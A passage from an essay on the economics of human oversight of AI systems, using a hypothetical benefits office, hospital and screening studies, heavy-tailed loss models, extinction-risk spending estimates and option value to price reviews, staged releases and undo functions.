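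It is a weaker reason to choose a worse model. With B, 150 severe errors remain uncorrected or are newly introduced if the model makes 500, compared with 38 if it makes 100. The difference is worth about $3.4 million a year, nearly five times the total cost of B. Even with no human reviewers, the better model would leave 60.

Reviewers may also lose the skill to check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this by assuming that people learn from cases in which the AI system fails and lose skill when they leave cases to it. The share of cases they must work on to keep their skill is

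γ ÷ (φ × π + γ)

If people learn from an AI system's failures as fast as their unused skill fades, they must work on 91% of cases when the system fails one time in 10, and 99% when it fails one time in 100. These figures assume that checking a correct output teaches nothing. If it taught half as much as dealing with a failure, the share would never rise above 67%. An organisation that relies on people to take over when its AI system fails should include this practice in the cost of oversight.

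### Two systems with nearly the same accuracy

How much review an AI system needs depends on its accuracy and also on how well it signals which of its answers are doubtful. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a cut-off went to a clinician. A system passed if the researchers could be 95% confident that at least 76% of the final answers were right. They chose each cut-off on half the cases, aiming for a margin above that target, and tested it on the other half.

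On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6% of cases to pass, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4, because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. After review, 85.6% of Sonnet 5's final answers were right, compared with 82.8% of GPT-5.4's.

Cost per prevented error captures this difference well. Comparing these results with each system's accuracy when working alone shows that Sonnet 5 needed about 2.3 reviews to prevent one wrong answer and GPT-5.4 needed about 3.9. At $10 a review, that is about $23 and $39 per prevented error. These costs are approximate because the accuracy figures for the systems working alone come from the half of the cases used to set the cut-offs. The costs also cover wrong answers of every severity.

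Another pair in the study is harder to rank. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were each right 66.4% of the time alone. To reach the target accuracy, Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%. But the nearest cut-off available for Qwen raised its accuracy well past the target, to 87.4%, while MiniMax reached 80.9%. For every 100 cases, Qwen needed 28 more reviews and prevented about 6.5 more wrong answers, at roughly $43 per extra wrong answer prevented. If the two systems cost the same to run, Qwen is the better choice for a hospital that would pay more than $43 to prevent a wrong answer, even though it needs nearly twice as much review. Chatrath and colleagues warn that the amount of review needed at a single target is a noisy way to compare systems.

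No clinicians reviewed the cases in this test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time. Sonnet 5 would still pass if that figure were 68%, but GPT-5.4 would pass only if it were at least 80.5%.

### Replacing a reader in breast screening

Few economic studies compare whole oversight designs. Baser counted 19 published economic evaluations of AI in health care, while US regulators have authorised 1,614 medical devices that use it. Two of the more useful evaluations concern breast screening in the UK, where two people normally read every scan.

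Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology*, simulated replacing one of the two readers with an AI system. In their main scenario, the AI system saved £4.89 per woman over her lifetime but reduced her quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by 0.00011, less than an hour of full health. This is a saving of £44,667 per QALY lost, more than twice their threshold of £20,000.

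Here the ratio is money saved per QALY lost, so a high figure is good. A manager used to buying whatever falls below the threshold would misread it and reject the AI system. Comparing net benefit avoids this confusion. The AI system's net benefit was £2.70 higher per woman, which is close to a tie, and it had only a 54% chance of being the more cost-effective option. The ratio is also reversed if the benefits office considers cutting back from B to A. The office would save $3,333 for each additional severe error it let through, far less than the $30,000 it would pay to prevent one.

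Vargas-Palacios and colleagues also tried a scenario in which the AI system was a few percentage points worse than human readers at both detecting cancers and clearing healthy women. No price per scan made it worth using. Even a free system would save about £21 per woman and lose health worth about £29. An organisation that replaces human checks with a cheaper design should work out how accurate that design must be to break even before it negotiates a price.

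Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, reached a more favourable result with a different AI system and data from a large Swedish trial, which they adapted to the UK. They compared three designs with the usual two human readers:

| Who reads the scan | Extra QALYs per woman | Extra cost per woman | Change in net benefit | Cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
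|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two people | – | – | – | 1,545 |
| One person and AI | 0.00019 | −£31 | +£35 | 1,506 |
| Two people and AI | 0.00023 | +£73 | −£68 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | 0.00009 | −£160 | +£161 | 1,535 |

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the price of a human reader. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues put it at £5.90 per scan, while Hill and Roadevin put it at £25.11. The AI systems cost about the same in both studies, at £4.72 and £5.91 per scan, so replacing a person with AI saves far more in Hill and Roadevin's study.

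The design with two people and AI would prevent the most deaths. Hill and Roadevin report that it costs £317,423 per QALY gained compared with current practice, already far above the threshold. Compared with one person and AI, it costs another £104 per woman for about 0.00004 more QALYs, or roughly £2.6 million per QALY. As with C at the benefits office, comparing the design with a weaker starting point makes the last layer of checking look much cheaper than it is.

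AI alone has the highest net benefit. Its effect on health is uncertain and could be a loss of 0.00077 QALYs per woman, but a loss of that size would be valued at only about £15, a tenth of the money it saves.

Keeping one person alongside the AI system would prevent 29 more deaths per 100,000 women than using AI alone, at roughly £440,000 each. If the health service can avert a death elsewhere for £153,000, as the York researchers estimate, it would save more lives by using AI alone and spending the savings on other care. If the savings left the health service, more women would die with no benefit to other patients.

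## Allowing for uncertainty about rare and extreme losses

The benefits office has about 500 severe errors in an ordinary year, enough to estimate their frequency from an audit, but it has no such record for disasters. Suppose a faulty update wrongly stopped the payments of all 100,000 disability claimants, and staff took so long to restore them that every stop became a severe error. At $30,000 each, the loss would be $3 billion. Even 20 years without a mass stoppage would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 14%, and no AI system will run unchanged for 20 years. The office still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a mass stoppage.

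### Averages that depend on the largest losses

An office that has timed 1,000 reviews knows the average time well, and the next review will hardly change it. The average loss from disasters is often less stable, because one event can cost more than all the earlier ones together. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed.

A common model for them is the power law. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the chance that an incident costs more than x million dollars is

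P(loss > x) = 1 ÷ xᵃ

The exponent, a, sets how quickly large losses become rare. When a is 2, a loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer. When a is 1.1, it is only about 13 times rarer. For any exponent above 1, the average loss in millions of dollars is

a ÷ (a − 1)

| Exponent | Median loss | Average loss | Incidents above $1 billion | Their share of the average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | $1.4m | $2m | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
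| 1.5 | $1.6m | $3m | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.2 | $1.8m | $6m | 1 in 4,000 | 25% |
| 1.1 | $1.9m | $11m | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | $2.0m | infinite | 1 in 1,000 | – |

The median incident costs between $1.4 million and $2 million in every row, so someone who has seen only a handful of incidents would struggle to tell the rows apart. At an exponent of 1.1, half the average loss comes from losses that occur once in 2,000 incidents. An organisation could easily record 100 incidents without seeing one of these losses, and would then estimate the average far too low.

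The average becomes infinite at 1 because a loss ten times larger is then ten times rarer. Losses between $1 million and $10 million add $2.3 million to the average, losses between $10 million and $100 million add another $2.3 million, and every tenfold range above that adds the same amount.

More data reduces this uncertainty slowly. If an organisation estimates an exponent of 1.5 from 20 incidents, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 2.16. The average loss is infinite at the low end and $1.9 million at the high end. With 200 incidents, the average would lie between about $2.4 million and $4.4 million, assuming that losses follow a power law at all. Few organisations will ever have 200 comparable AI incidents to study.

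Real losses have a maximum, but where an analyst sets it can change the result considerably. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $1 billion might count every larger loss as $1 billion. At an exponent of 1.1, this cuts its average loss from $11 million to $6 million, and the other $5 million falls on people outside the company.

Suppose a check costs $5 million for each incident it prevents. It is worth buying at an exponent of 1.1 if the organisation counts everyone's losses, but not at an exponent of 2. The organisation can measure the check's cost accurately and still make the wrong choice, because its spending threshold depends on an assumed exponent. It should at least tell the people approving the budget which exponent and maximum loss it used.

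### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about rare, extreme losses can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, a result known as the dismal theorem.

The argument starts from the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Suppose its value quadruples whenever consumption halves, so that after three halvings it is worth 64 times as much. To work out how much to give up now to provide for a possible bad future, an economist multiplies each of these values by its probability and adds the results. The total is finite if each further halving is ten times less likely than the last, because the terms shrink. But if each is half as likely as the last, the terms double every time and the total is infinite.

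Weitzman showed that the second situation can arise from limited data alone. If outcomes followed a bell curve and economists knew its exact width, extreme falls in consumption would become rare fast enough to keep the total finite. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the chance that the true width is larger than the estimate makes the tail so heavy that eventually each further halving of consumption is almost as likely as the one before. Society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one more certain dollar in the future.

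He capped how bad the worst outcome could be instead of recommending unlimited spending. He set the cap using a figure that resembles a value of a statistical life (VSL) for civilisation as a whole, and showed that the answer keeps growing as the cap rises. Since nobody knows where the cap belongs, the analysis may reflect little more than the analyst's guess about it.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Besides a heavy tail, it requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, so that people would pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of losing everything. People don't behave that way towards remote dangers such as asteroids. If losing everything is a finite harm, the expected harm is finite too.

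Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity but doesn't establish how large the finite harm is. This matters little for the benefits office, because the worst harm it can cause is roughly $3 billion. A developer that thinks its system could contribute to human extinction has no comparable figure, and its budget may depend on the cap in the way that worried Weitzman.

### Three ways to decide without an agreed probability

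Suppose the benefits office could release every update to a small group of claims first, at a cost of $600,000 a year, and that, for simplicity, this would remove the risk of a mass stoppage entirely. Three engineers estimate the chance of a mass stoppage in any year at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Depending on which estimate the office uses, the staged release is worth $30,000, $300,000 or $3 million a year.

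One approach is to take the expected value over the whole range of estimates. If the office trusts the engineers equally, the average probability is about 1 in 2,700 and the staged release is worth $1.11 million, so the office should buy it. If the office used only the middle estimate, it would value the release at $300,000 and refuse. The average is much higher than the middle estimate because the most worried engineer's estimate accounts for 90% of it. If the office gave that engineer less than about 15% of the weight and split the rest equally, the staged release would no longer be worth its cost.

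Those weights are themselves guesses, and many people are uncomfortable relying on them. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this discomfort in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning color is red or black. No single estimate of the unknown mix can justify both choices, because if the chance of drawing red from the second urn is below 50%, the chance of drawing black must be above 50%. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion.

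Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned it into a decision rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker considers every probability that seems reasonable, calculates each option's average result under the probability least favourable to it, and picks the option with the best such result. The office would therefore act as if the probability were 1 in 1,000 and pay up to $3 million.

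The maxmin rule has a weakness, which is that one person's estimate can decide the outcome. If a fourth engineer answered 1 in 100 and the office had no grounds for excluding that answer, the office would have to be willing to pay $30 million. A milder rule gives pessimistic estimates extra weight but still counts the others. Using only the original three estimates, with half the weight on the most pessimistic and half on the average, the staged release would be worth about $2.1 million.

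Under weaker versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Few economists would object to that. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something potentially harmful to show first that it is safe.

Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because precautions carry risks too, as the staged release does. Suppose the office makes four updates a year, each of which fixes a fault that causes one severe error a week that the other checks miss. If the staged release delays each update by five weeks, it allows 20 extra severe errors a year. At $30,000 each, they cost $600,000, which doubles the cost of the precaution to $1.2 million.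 The expected benefit is $1.11 million, so on the average estimate the precaution now does slightly more harm than good, although the maxmin rule still favours it.

Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided the people applying it consider what the precautions cost. That is reasonable, though it leaves open how much cost is too much. The office knows enough about a mass stoppage for an average to be worth calculating, and I expect it to argue mostly about how seriously to take the engineer who said 1 in 1,000.

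### Asking what the probability would have to be

Break-even analysis starts from the decision and works backwards. If a control costs C a year and would prevent a loss of L, it pays for itself when it cuts the yearly probability of the loss by more than

C ÷ L

A $2 million control against a $10 billion loss is worth its cost only if it cuts the probability of that loss by more than 1 in 5,000. Decision-makers need to agree on whether the cut exceeds that threshold, but not on the exact probability. Halving a 1-in-1,000 risk cuts it by 1 in 2,000, which is well above the threshold, while halving a 1-in-10,000 risk cuts it by only 1 in 20,000, which is below it. Since no control can remove more risk than there is, a manager who is sure that the risk is below 1 in 5,000 can reject the control without asking how well it works.

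With the delay included, the staged release at the benefits office breaks even at a risk of 1 in 2,500 ($1.2 million ÷ $3 billion). Two of the three engineers put the risk well below that, and one puts it well above. The office doesn't have to decide between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, because both are below the break-even point and lead to the same decision.

The method is easy to abuse because cutting the probability of a loss by 1 in 5,000 sounds easy, so a supplier may treat it as obvious that its product does so. A buyer should ask which failures the control would stop and how likely each one is. The buyer should also use a range for the size of the loss. If the loss could be from $1 billion to $100 billion, the break-even cut for a $2 million control runs from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000.

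An October 2025 report by the US research organisation RAND uses cost-benefit logic in this way to explore what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. It covers prevention, mitigation and response. Response is easy to forget when a budget counts only prevented errors, but reducing the size of a loss can be worth as much as reducing its probability. If a $10 billion loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, a recovery plan that cuts the loss by a fifth is worth $2 million a year.

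Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to take recovery seriously. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with little slack, whatever safety devices people install, because failures interact in ways nobody can foresee. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common. He cites earlier work with David Frelinger that uses past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to describe plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Most would fall far short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel much of the benefit of AI. Such incidents would also leave records, which makes them easier to budget for than extinction.

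### How much to spend against extinction

There are no records for extinction, but Jones (2025) tries to set a budget for preventing it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the value of a statistical life (VSL). If US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the risk might materialise, that could justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year, before allowing for how well the spending works. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

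His model has one typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best share to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. Jones considers an effectiveness of 0.01 cautious. With that value and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

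In the full model, the effectiveness of spending changes with the amount spent. Jones's baseline is a one-time extinction risk of 1% after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He places no value on future generations. Each dollar given up reduces welfare more than the last, which keeps the model from recommending that people spend nearly everything they have.

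| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---:|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Value of life $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| At most 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend is below the baseline both when spending is more effective, because a smaller sum removes most of the removable risk, and when it is less effective, because each dollar buys less safety. Below a certain effectiveness, no spending is worthwhile. Jones shows that the best amount falls to zero if spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

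He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2% and varying the other uncertain inputs over wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but spending nothing was still best in 12.8% of the simulations.

For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, so even the low end of these results is a very large programme. The 65.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much a dollar of AI safety spending reduces extinction risk, so it isn't the probability that such a programme is justified. The 8.1% is an average of the best spending levels in different possible worlds. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which world it is in, and the best single budget could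 be higher or lower than 8.1%.

The paper's strongest argument is that the case for a large budget doesn't depend on caring about distant generations. Someone who accepts a 1% risk and the usual value of life has to be quite pessimistic about what the spending would achieve to conclude that it should be zero. Such pessimism may be right, since funding research doesn't guarantee that it works.

### What spending on asteroids suggests

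Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest much more, but doubts that the value of a statistical life (VSL) shows what people would pay to avoid extinction. Using the VSL that way assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. It also relies on evidence from cases such as car safety, where the people who pay get most of the protection, whereas a country that reduces the risk of human extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

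She looks instead at what governments spend on deflecting asteroids. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft tested this by changing the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier puts the cost of US work on planetary defence at a generous $3 billion, and estimates that it cut the ten-year probability of a strike that wipes out the US population by about 12 in a million. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,000 expected deaths, at about $0.75 million each. In Jones's model, the life that remains after ten years is worth $7.5 million.

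The tenfold gap is less exact than it looks. Chevalier's probability includes smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, and counting those as killing every American exaggerates the lives saved. Leaving them out raises the cost to about $1.2 million per life. The calculation also assumes that another $3 billion would have bought as much protection as the first. Chevalier acknowledges that the government may have stopped because further measures were much less effective, not because it valued a life at $0.75 million. But these corrections probably don't close the gap, and most countries spend almost nothing on protection from asteroids.

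Low government spending doesn't prove that the public wants little spent. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. She suggests that people find small probabilities hard to judge, so they struggle to tell whether a government is spending enough. This is harder still with AI, because astronomers can track an asteroid, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is a matter of opinion. Countries may also leave others to pay, or gain an advantage by developing AI faster while their rivals hold back.

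Suppose the US government considered a one-off $10 billion research programme and counted only the American lives it might save from extinction. At $7.5 million per life, the programme would break even if it cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 255,000. At $0.75 million, the required cut would be 1 in 25,500. Someone who expects a cut of 1 in 1,000 should support the programme at either value, and someone who expects no cut should oppose it. For a programme of this size, whether the research would work therefore matters more than the dispute between Jones and Chevalier over the value of a life. The dispute matters more at the scale of spending Jones considers, where the last dollars spent reduce the risk by much less.

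### When an agency leaves out an uncertain benefit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded to uncertainty about the dollar value of some air-pollution rules' health benefits by no longer estimating it. Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the decision to 12 January 2026, when the agency released its economic analysis of a rule on new gas-burning turbines. The decision covers fine particles and ozone, which contribute to heart and lung disease. The agency still estimates the rules' costs to industry in dollars.

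The agency defends the change by saying that it used to publish specific estimates without ranges or other caveats, and that the effects have become more uncertain as emissions have fallen. It says it still considers people's health and will keep quantifying emissions, but won't put a dollar value on their effects until it trusts its models enough. Some of its rules on hazardous pollutants already describe health benefits without pricing them. GBH quotes Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, as saying that the courts require the agency to consider costs and benefits but not in any particular way. He added that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to price both.

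W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks more than four decades ago, was much more critical. In an email quoted in a report on Carrier Management, an insurance news site, he called it "unprecedented" to value the expected lives saved at zero and warned that abandoning such values would undermine the case for all health, safety and environmental rules. He also said that the air rules in question account for a dominant share of the lives saved by recent EPA regulation.

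Viscusi's description fits the arithmetic, although the EPA denies that it values lives at zero and has dropped dollar values for only two pollutants. A total that includes the costs in dollars and leaves the benefits blank is the same as one that sets the benefits at zero. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, told NPR that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore.

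The EPA's complaint about missing ranges is fair, but it could supply them. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under President Biden, points out in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting* that the EPA has published ranges before. Break-even analysis would also have helped. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026), the agency had estimated that an earlier rule on fine particles could bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every $1 spent. A careful official would start with a lower figure, but even a twentieth of $77 is almost $4 of benefit per dollar. An official who opposes the rule because of uncertainty should have to explain why the true figure might be below $1.

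If an agency declines to publish its own estimate of a harm, outside analysts will still estimate it, and the public will have only their figures. For example, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the extra air-pollution damage from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

An AI deployer can make the same mistake implicitly. The benefits office's accounts show the exact cost of a staged release but not the risk of a mass stoppage. If the office leaves that risk out of its budget because the engineers disagree about it, it treats the risk as zero, which is lower than any of their estimates.

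### When to buy information instead of more review

When the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the office can pay to find out more. Information is worth buying only if it could change a decision, and its value is the expected gain from choosing better.

By this test, the office should not pay for a larger audit just to choose between its three oversight designs. B is worth buying across the whole range of severe error counts that the first audit did not rule out. Even at the top of that range, about 1,170 severe errors a year, moving from B to C would cost about $60,000 for each extra error prevented, twice the office's threshold.

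The staged release costs $1.2 million and is worth $1.11 million on the average of the three engineers' estimates, so without more information the office would turn it down. Suppose a study could show for certain which engineer was right. If it were the most worried one, which has a one-in-three chance, the release would be worth $3 million, and the office would buy it and gain $1.8 million after its cost. Otherwise the office would still turn it down. The study is therefore worth a third of $1.8 million, or $600,000, for each year that its answer stays valid.

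No study of such a rare event could be certain. Suppose instead that the study gives a warning 80% of the time if the most worried engineer is right, and 20% of the time if one of the others is. The office would get a warning with probability 40%, and a warning would raise the chance that the worried engineer is right from a third to two-thirds. The staged release would then be worth about $2.06 million, $855,000 more than its cost. Without a warning, it would be worth only $480,000, which is less than its cost, so the office would refuse it. The study is therefore worth 40% of $855,000, or $342,000.

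By comparison, reviewing the next-riskiest 5% of decisions would cost $500,000 and correct 16 severe errors, a benefit worth $480,000, so the office would expect to lose $20,000. If the study cost $200,000, the office would expect to gain $142,000 from it in the first year.

The study couldn't directly measure how often mass stoppages happen, but it could test the steps that lead to one. Engineers could plant faults in a copy of the system and count how many get through the pre-release checks. Staff could rehearse restoring 100,000 payments. If they finished before the payments were due, a mass stoppage would no longer be a $3 billion loss. The office might learn more from that rehearsal than from asking a fourth engineer for a probability.

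Information takes time to arrive, and the risk continues in the meantime. If the study took six months, the office could run the staged release until it had the results. On the average estimate, this would cost $600,000 and prevent $555,000 of expected harm, a net cost of $45,000. (Keeping a choice open has a further value when the harm can't be undone.)

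## Allowing for harm that cannot be undone

Whether a loss can be repaired affects both when an organisation should check an action and how much it should spend on checking. Severity weights don't capture this, because they reflect only the size of the loss. If a faulty update stopped 100,000 disability payments a week before they were due, and staff restored them all in time, the claimants would lose very little. If the AI system deleted the only copy of a letter from a doctor who has since died, the claimant might lose only a few hundred dollars, but nobody could recover the letter.

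### Degrees of irreversibility

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean either that a decision closes off choices that might turn out to be valuable, or that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from a loss of money.

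Most errors are partly reversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis of environmental policy, gives the example of a forest that farmers have cleared. A second forest may grow there that looks much like the first but has a different ecology. Similarly, the benefits office can repay a claimant whose payment it wrongly stopped, but the claimant may already have been evicted.

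The office's $30,000 spending threshold already allows for harm that cannot be undone, because it excludes the missing payment and counts only losses that a late repayment does little to undo.

### Checking before an action or after it

Suppose an AI agent takes an action that gains $100 if it is right and has a 2% chance of being wrong. A person can check the action first for $10, and for now we assume the check is perfect. The expected gain before losses is $98. If a wrong action permanently loses $3,000, the expected loss is $60, so acting without the check is worth $38 on average. If staff can undo a wrong action for $200, the expected loss is only $4.

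| | Wrong action loses $3,000 for good | Wrong action costs $200 to undo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Act at once | $38 | $94 |
| Check first | $88 | $88 |

The check is worth buying only for the irreversible action, although both actions have a 2% chance of error. The check costs $10, which is 2% of $500, so the break-even loss is $500. This is the same rule as the review cut-off, with the loss from this action as the spending threshold. The check is therefore worth buying when an error would require a $600 repair, but not when it would cause a permanent loss of $400.

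The undo function also has to work, because the organisation loses the full $3,000 if it fails. Acting at once is as good as checking first only if staff can undo at least 89% of wrong actions. A software supplier who calls an action reversible should be able to show how often people have reversed it, including on a day when many actions went wrong together.

Making an action reversible is a form of oversight. If an organisation has no way to check actions, adding the $200 undo function raises the value of each action by $56, from $38 to $94. If it already checks every action, the gain is only $6, because the checks were preventing the same losses.

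The $94 figure holds only if people discover wrong actions without looking for them, as when a customer complains about a double charge. If a reviewer has to examine every action afterwards at $10 each, acting first is worth $84, which is $4 less than checking first. Acting first is then better only if waiting for approval costs more than $4 per action.

This favours treating decisions to start and stop payments differently at the benefits office. The office can often recover a wrongly granted payment. If 2% of grants were wrong and recovering the money cost $300 each time, the expected loss would be $6 per grant, less than the $10 cost of a review. Skipping the review would also spare the applicant a wait. Wrongly stopping a disability payment can do permanent harm within weeks, so if the office has to choose, it should have its reviewers check decisions to stop payments before they take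 effect. It could also give claimants three weeks' notice and keep paying in the meantime, so that some of them could report the error before it did any harm.

### What a choice is worth while it stays open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that keeping a choice open can have a value of its own when better information will arrive later. Environmental economists call this value quasi-option value, and investment economists call a closely related idea option value.

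The OECD chapter uses the example of a forest that a government can clear for farming now, clear later or keep. Clearing cannot be undone. Farming would bring $60 million now and $100 million later. The standing forest is worth $20 million now, and its later value is equally likely to be $200 million or $20 million, depending on which species live there. A survey will establish that before the government decides again.

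| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---:|
| Clear now | $160m |
| Commit now to keeping the forest | $130m |
| Wait for the survey, then choose | $170m |

If the government compared only the first two rows, it would clear the forest. By waiting, it can keep the forest if the survey finds valuable species and clear it otherwise. Waiting is worth $10 million more than the better of the two commitments, and this difference is the quasi-option value. The calculation uses expected values, so the government gains from waiting even if it isn't averse to risk.

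Without the survey, waiting would be worth only $130 million, because the government would learn nothing in the meantime. Delay has option value only if someone will learn something and can still act on it.

Checking an AI agent's action means waiting briefly for information before acting. When a wrong action permanently loses $3,000, the check raises the expected value from $38 to $88, so its option value is $50 after subtracting its cost. When staff can undo the action for $200, the choice stays open even after the agent acts, and paying $10 for the check loses money.

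The same reasoning applies to larger decisions. If the benefits office dismissed all its experienced caseworkers as soon as the AI system arrived, and the system then turned out badly, the office would struggle to replace them. Keeping some of them for a year costs their wages but lets the office return to human casework if it needs to.

### When the information comes from acting

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describes the setting that Arrow and Fisher assumed as "independent learning", in which information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. But an organisation deciding whether to use an AI system often learns how frequently the system fails mainly by running it.

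Suppose the benefits office is considering an AI system for 100,000 claims of a new type. Each action gains $100 if right and permanently loses $3,000 if wrong. The error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 6%, and the office has enough specialist reviewers to check only 1,000 claims. Each unchecked action would be worth an average of $69 at the lower error rate and minus $86 at the higher one, or minus $8.50 overall. If the office expected to learn nothing more about the error rate, it would leave the unchecked claims to its staff, and waiting a year wouldn't help.

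It should instead run the system on 1,000 claims and have reviewers approve every action. The reviewers would stop the wrong actions before they did any harm, and they would find about 10 or about 60 of them, which is enough to tell the two error rates apart. If they found 10, the other 99,000 claims would be worth about $6.8 million. The chance of that is one half, so the trial's information is worth about $3.4 million.

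### Whether irreversible harm deserves a premium

Sunstein describes a case for an "irreversibility premium". When regulators don't know the size, timing or likelihood of an irreversible loss, they should be willing to pay extra to keep the ability to prevent it. If the danger turns out to be small, they never use that ability, much as a homeowner may never claim on an insurance policy.

The usual objection is that the premium counts irreversibility twice. The OECD says that quasi-option value is "not a component of total economic value", although authors often treat it as one. It regards the concept as a reminder to compare all the choices, including waiting. Once an analyst has done that, no separate premium is needed.

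The forest example shows when each side is right. An analyst who compares only clearing now with keeping the forest forever gets $160 million against $130 million and wrongly decides to clear. Adding a $40 million premium to the value of keeping the forest corrects this, because the analyst left out the option to choose later, which is worth $40 million. But if farming would bring $90 million in the first period instead of $60 million, clearing now is worth $190 million and waiting is still worth $170 million, so the government should clear. An analyst who includes the survey and also adds the premium will value waiting at $210 million, and the government will lose $20 million by following that advice.

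The same mistake is easy to make with an AI agent. In the first example, the loss is $3,000 instead of $200 because nobody can undo it, so the figure already includes the irreversibility. Suppose a check costs $70 instead of $10. Acting at once is worth $38 and checking first is worth $28, so the organisation should act. If a cautious manager doubles the loss to $6,000 because it is permanent, acting appears to be worth minus $22. The organisation will then buy the check and be $10 worse off on every action than if it had acted at once.

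The objection is correct about a full model, but few oversight budgets are based on one. A cost per prevented severe error leaves out later choices, such as waiting, running a trial or adding an undo function. If an organisation can list those choices, it should price each of them. If it can't, a premium is a rough substitute, and the people approving the budget should see how large it is.

Published research contains no standard figure for quasi-option value. The OECD cites a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more, they needed compensation of over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. An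 organisation would have no reason to think a multiplier from either study fitted its own AI system.

Sunstein's other idea, that some losses differ in kind from money, doesn't lead to a premium. He says that what is lost in these cases is not infinitely valuable, and that recognising the difference doesn't imply any particular policy. Someone who thinks $14.2 million doesn't express what is lost when a claimant dies won't think $20 million does either. An organisation can respond to that view by adopting a rule, such as requiring a person's approval before any AI system stops a disability payment, and then reporting what the rule costs.

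### Why expecting to learn can make people less cautious

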